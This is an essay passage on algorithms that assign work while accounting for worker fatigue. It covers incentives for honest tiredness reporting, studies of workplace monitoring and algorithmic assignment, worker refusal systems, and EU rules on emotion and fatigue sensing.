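Most studies of allocators use simulated workers, so they can't show how much workers' responses to the measure matter. The trial by You and Ji involved real people, but their exertion ratings didn't affect which tasks they got, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

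### When is honesty the worker's best choice?

A simple game shows what a handler's honesty depends on. When a hard case arrives, the handler says whether she is tired or rested. If she says "rested", she gets the case and a bonus on top of her salary. If she says "tired", the AI system gets the case and she receives only her salary. When she is rested, the effort of a hard case is as bad for her as losing £2. When she is tired, it is as bad as losing £6.

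| Bonus | Gain from saying "rested" when rested | Gain from saying "rested" when tired | Her best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | −£2.00 | −£6.00 | Always "tired" |
| £3.50 | £1.50 | −£2.50 | The truth |
| £7 | £5.00 | £1.00 | Always "rested" |

The worker does best by reporting her tiredness honestly in both states if the bonus is between £2 and £6. With a salary alone she overstates her tiredness, and with a large bonus she hides it.

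The same idea works when tiredness comes in degrees. Suppose the office fixes a price of £3.50, then asks her to name the smallest bonus for which she would take the case. If she names £3.50 or less, she gets the case and the office pays her £3.50, whatever number she named. She can't do better than tell the truth. If the effort costs her £2, she would miss a gain of £1.50 by naming more than £3.50. If it costs her £5, she would lose £1.50 by naming £3.50 or less and getting the case. If the office instead paid her the number she named, she would ask for £3.50 even when £2 was enough.

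The office gains £3.50, before counting fatigue, when she takes a hard case that would otherwise go to the AI system. If her bonus is also £3.50, she takes a case whenever the office's gain exceeds her cost, but she receives the whole gain. With a bonus of £2.50, the office would keep £1 for each case she takes but lose her help on cases that cost her between £2.50 and £3.50.

The rule also depends on how much she needs the money. If she is behind on her rent and each pound matters twice as much to her as usual, a bonus of £3.50 is worth as much to her as £7 normally would be, and she hides her tiredness. She would be honest about it only if the bonus were between £1 and £3. A bonus of £2.50 would keep both her and a colleague with the same effort costs but no money worries honest. If each pound mattered four times as much to her, no single bonus would do this for both.

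### Managers can move the threshold or the target

Managers have an incentive to raise the fatigue limit. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lets the handler take a ninth hard case each day, which is worth £3.50 to the office, or £875 over 250 working days. A manager under pressure may find reasons to think the old limit was too cautious.

A manager can also leave the limit on hard cases unchanged and fill the time it frees with other work. Suppose the allocator moves four of the handler's 12 hard cases to the AI system. Her fatigue at the end of the day falls from 1.20 to 0.80, and she has 40 spare minutes. If the manager fills them with eight routine cases, at five minutes and 0.05 of fatigue each, her fatigue returns to 1.20. A report that counted only hard cases would still show an improvement. A limit on her total fatigue would prevent this if it covered work the manager assigns by hand.

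Raising targets in response to workers' answers also discourages honest reporting. With the bonus of £3.50, saying "rested" truthfully gains the handler £1.50. But if the manager takes each such answer as a sign that the handler can do more, and adds one hard case with no bonus to her target for next week, the answer later costs her £2, so she is better off saying "tired". Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people hold back because good performance raises what their employer expects next time. The office can weaken it by fixing targets for a year and keeping the answers from whoever sets the targets.

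### What monitoring does to people

Measuring people can also affect them directly. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples from 63 studies of electronic monitoring at work. Their meta-analysis gives these average correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

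| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Employers often introduce monitoring to prevent counterproductive behaviour, which includes working less than agreed and wasting the organisation's resources. The correlations are small. If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress would mean that monitored workers were about a fifth of a standard deviation more stressed than the others. But Siegel and colleagues found no gain in average performance to offset the added stress, although they had expected one.

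The correlations vary widely between workplaces. For stress, the standard deviation of the true correlations was 0.18, larger than the average correlation. If they follow a bell curve, monitoring goes with less stress in roughly a quarter of settings. How employers use the data may explain some of the variation. In studies where the monitoring system gave people feedback, the correlation was −0.31 for satisfaction and 0.27 for stress, compared with −0.10 and −0.02 in studies without feedback. The negative correlation with satisfaction was also stronger when monitoring came with performance targets. An office that showed its handlers a live fatigue score beside a daily target would combine feedback with targets.

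Studies in real workplaces found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress, while laboratory studies found none. Nobody's job depends on a laboratory task, so the workplace figure may be closer to the truth. However, most workplace studies did not assign monitoring at random, and stressful workplaces may monitor more. Too few studies examined monitoring for employees' own development to estimate its effect on stress or satisfaction. The evidence is therefore of little use for predicting the effects of sensors that exist only to spare people strain.

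Knowing that they are being monitored can affect workers separately from the monitoring itself. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* describes a field experiment on AI that tracked employees and suggested improvements. Better feedback can raise productivity, but telling employees that the feedback comes from AI can lower productivity. An employer can't avoid this loss by hiding the AI's role, at least where the law or basic decency requires it to tell people how it is measuring them.

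### Alibaba's pickers and Peru's environmental analysts

Workers may also respond to the fact that an algorithm assigns their work, whatever the algorithm measures. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 test of this in a warehouse of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Pickers there collect goods from shelves using lists of about 20 items. For 15 days, half of the pickers got their lists from a person, and half got them from a machine by scanning a barcode. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups, so only the apparent source differed.

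Workers who got their lists from the algorithm rated the process fairer by about one standard deviation and picked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently. A likely reason, according to McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, is that some lists involve heavier goods or longer walks, and pickers worry that a human manager will hand these out unfairly. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the gains were largest among workers who cared most about fairness.

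The experiment covered only 50 workers, though it recorded nearly 4,500 lists, and a second experiment with other workers had similar results. The implications for well-being are mixed. Feeling fairly treated is good for people, but these pickers earned an hourly wage, so those who worked 16% faster carried more goods for the same pay. The pickers' trust also came from who they believed was deciding, so they might trust an unfair algorithm just as much until they noticed it was unfair. I expect much of that trust would disappear if they learned that colleagues were getting light lists by claiming to be tired.

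In Peru, by contrast, the assignments themselves changed. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied 95 legal analysts at the national environmental enforcement agency, who handled 1,405 cases against companies. Managers continued to assign cases to some analysts, while an algorithm assigned them to the others. The algorithm was designed to get as many cases completed as possible within each analyst's capacity, and it also evened out workloads. Analysts finished about 40% of the cases assigned by managers on time, and the share was about 5 percentage points lower for cases assigned by the algorithm. Fines and appeals did not differ.

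Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, but the algorithm stopped matching them this way because it lacked much of what managers knew about their staff. Ferreira and Cermeño León separately tested suggested completion dates, which raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mainly in cases that managers had assigned. The agency's cases were not interchangeable in the way the pickers' lists largely were. A claims office is more like the Peruvian agency, so its managers should probably be able to correct the allocator. This would also let them bypass its limits, which is a reason to record every correction.

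Workers' acceptance of an algorithm is weak evidence that it treats them well. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), participants made iron pickaxes in a virtual world while a manager avatar watched. As the title indicates, those with an AI manager tolerated lower pay without losing motivation. An employer could use that tolerance to pay people less.

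### Refusing a task

Another approach gives workers some control over the assignment itself. In *Personalized Task Reassignment in Industry 5.0*, Diamantini, Pisacane and colleagues (2025) propose a system in which each worker wears a device, such as a fitness band linked to a phone. Every type of task has an estimated stress level between 0 and 1. When the device detects that a worker is too stressed for some of her remaining tasks, it refuses them automatically. At regular intervals, a central program collects the refusals and reassigns everyone's tasks, using conventional optimisation instead of a learned policy.

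The program can't give a worker a task she has refused. Otherwise it minimises the sum of penalties for moving tasks between people, unassigned tasks, extra stress and overtime. Diamantini and colleagues describe the stress penalty as very large, but in their experiments they set it at 20 per unit, compared with 100 for each unassigned task. Pushing someone 10% above her usual maximum stress level therefore added 2 points, a fiftieth of the penalty for leaving a task undone. The researchers deliberately set the stress penalty lower, accepting some extra stress to get all the work done.

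In tests on 54 artificial workplaces with 100 workers each, the program assigned every task in all but one workplace. At most three people went above their usual stress level, by an average of 2.2%. Workers who had to stay late stayed an average of 3.28 minutes, and total overtime averaged 4.14 minutes per workplace. At the claims office's wage of 50 pence a minute, the overtime in each workplace would cost about £2 on average, not counting the cost of the devices.

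These losses were small even though workers refused between about a fifth and more than half of all tasks. Refusals were most common where the stated probability that a worker would refuse any task was lowest, so the published probabilities may be reversed. The test covered only a single moment in each workplace, so it can't show whether the people who take over the refused tasks would become stressed and start refusing too.

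Real workers have no reason to cheat in such a test. In the reporting game, letting workers refuse tasks without losing pay is the same as setting the bonus to zero, so a worker who could influence her device would refuse every unpleasant task. The work would then fall on colleagues who refuse less. Paying a bonus for stressful tasks would reduce this problem but would also tempt people who need money to take on too much.

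The design partly protects privacy, because the device doesn't send the reasons for a refusal. But the program has a stress level for every task, so if a worker's device refuses everything above 0.6 and accepts everything below it, her employer can work out how much stress she can take that day.

### Choosing how to work with a robot

Workers can also make choices without reporting anything about themselves. In *Influence of task decision autonomy on physical ergonomics and robot performances* (Pantano, Yang and colleagues, 2022), 16 untrained people built stacks of fragile parts and insulating layers with a robot arm. The robot moved the parts and layers, while the person placed spacers and removed sheets of paper. Participants could decide where the parts lay, and the robot used a camera to find them, but the division of tasks stayed the same.

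Participants felt highly autonomous when they could choose where to place the parts. Pantano and colleagues had also expected better posture, but found no change in efficiency or in injury risk as measured by RULA. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The results suggest that workers can be given some autonomy with little loss of efficiency, and that people don't automatically choose the arrangement that is best for their bodies.

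Tausch, Kluge and Adolph (2020), in *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction*, describe a worker who divides tasks with a robot during the day. If her hands begin to hurt, she passes the next fiddly job to the robot. If the robot does a task badly, she takes the task back. When she gives no instruction, the robot eventually starts a task. They argue from psychological theory that this influence supports motivation and satisfaction, but they do not test this in an experiment.

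Letting a worker turn down tasks makes use of what she knows about her own hands, without a sensor or a questionnaire. It works best when the robot takes over the tasks she turns down. If a colleague has to do them, her choice raises a question of fairness between them.

### What European law permits in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work since February 2025, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or heartbeat, so it does not apply to an ordinary survey that asks people how they feel.

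The ban does not generally cover sensing physical fatigue. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue from emotions, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The ban therefore covers an allocator that infers frustration or boredom from a worker's face, but not one that estimates muscle fatigue from movements.

Under the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines, the exception doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work or systems that detect burnout. A device like the one Diamantini and colleagues propose could therefore be illegal if it used AI to infer emotional stress. Keeping the result on the device probably wouldn't make it legal, because the ban applies to using the system, not just to sharing its output. Mental workload lies somewhere between fatigue and emotion, and the Act doesn't specify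 how to classify it.

A fatigue sensor that falls outside the ban may still be unlawful. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection, and an employee's consent is often a poor legal basis because she may not feel free to say no.

The Platform Work Directive has stricter rules for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which assign work through an app. It forbids them to use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, even for safety reasons. It also forbids them to infer a person's health, which could rule out some estimates of fatigue. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers gain the right to get information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest those decisions. For platform workers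 who count as employees, companies must not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on them or endanger their physical or mental health. A platform can follow that rule without data on workers' moods by limiting their hours, distances and loads.

The directive covers about 43 million people (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), but it doesn't apply to an ordinary insurance office. It also needs national laws to take full effect, and these were due by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver (reported in Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts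 of the directive. In Germany, the upper house of parliament recently had to ask the government for a draft law (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*).

In most of the EU, a courier can't yet rely on the full set of rules against a private platform. The AI Act's ban already applies in every member state because it doesn't need national laws to take effect.

### Does a well-being term excuse surveillance?

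Critics can argue that a well-being term gives employers a respectable reason to watch people more closely. A handler who objects to a camera that measures her output may find it harder to object to one that is supposed to protect her back. A manager can then use the data to pick out slow or frail workers, and a later owner of the company may not feel bound by earlier promises. Monitoring is also linked to stress, so a sensor could cause some of the strain it is meant to reduce.

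Khan, Tumrani and colleagues (2026) give this criticism some support in *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, a review of 134 publications on systems that combine data about workers with models of machines and tasks. They find that such systems are often called "human-centric" without showing any measurable benefit to workers. They propose reserving the label for systems that meet several conditions, including a measured benefit to workers and a right for workers to question, reject or override important decisions.

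The case for keeping a well-being term in the reward is that an allocator without one still affects people's well-being but is rewarded for protecting it only when doing so also raises productivity. The allocator also usually records who did what, how fast and how well. Removing the term would end the only use of data meant to benefit workers, while their productivity would still be monitored.

Both arguments are strong, but the first is mostly about sensors on people's bodies, which a well-being term doesn't always need. The claims office calculates fatigue from the number and type of cases, which it already records. Smit and colleagues used the weight of the goods, and the hospital roster used night shifts and short gaps between shifts. An employer can start with such records and add a sensor only if a trial shows that it prevents harm the records miss.

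Task records miss differences between people, but a handler recovering from an operation could ask for their limit to be lowered without giving a reason, much as a device can reject a task without reporting why. Some people would ask just to get easier days, so the office would still need a bonus for hard cases. That bonus would have to be small enough that nobody has to hide an injury to pay the rent.
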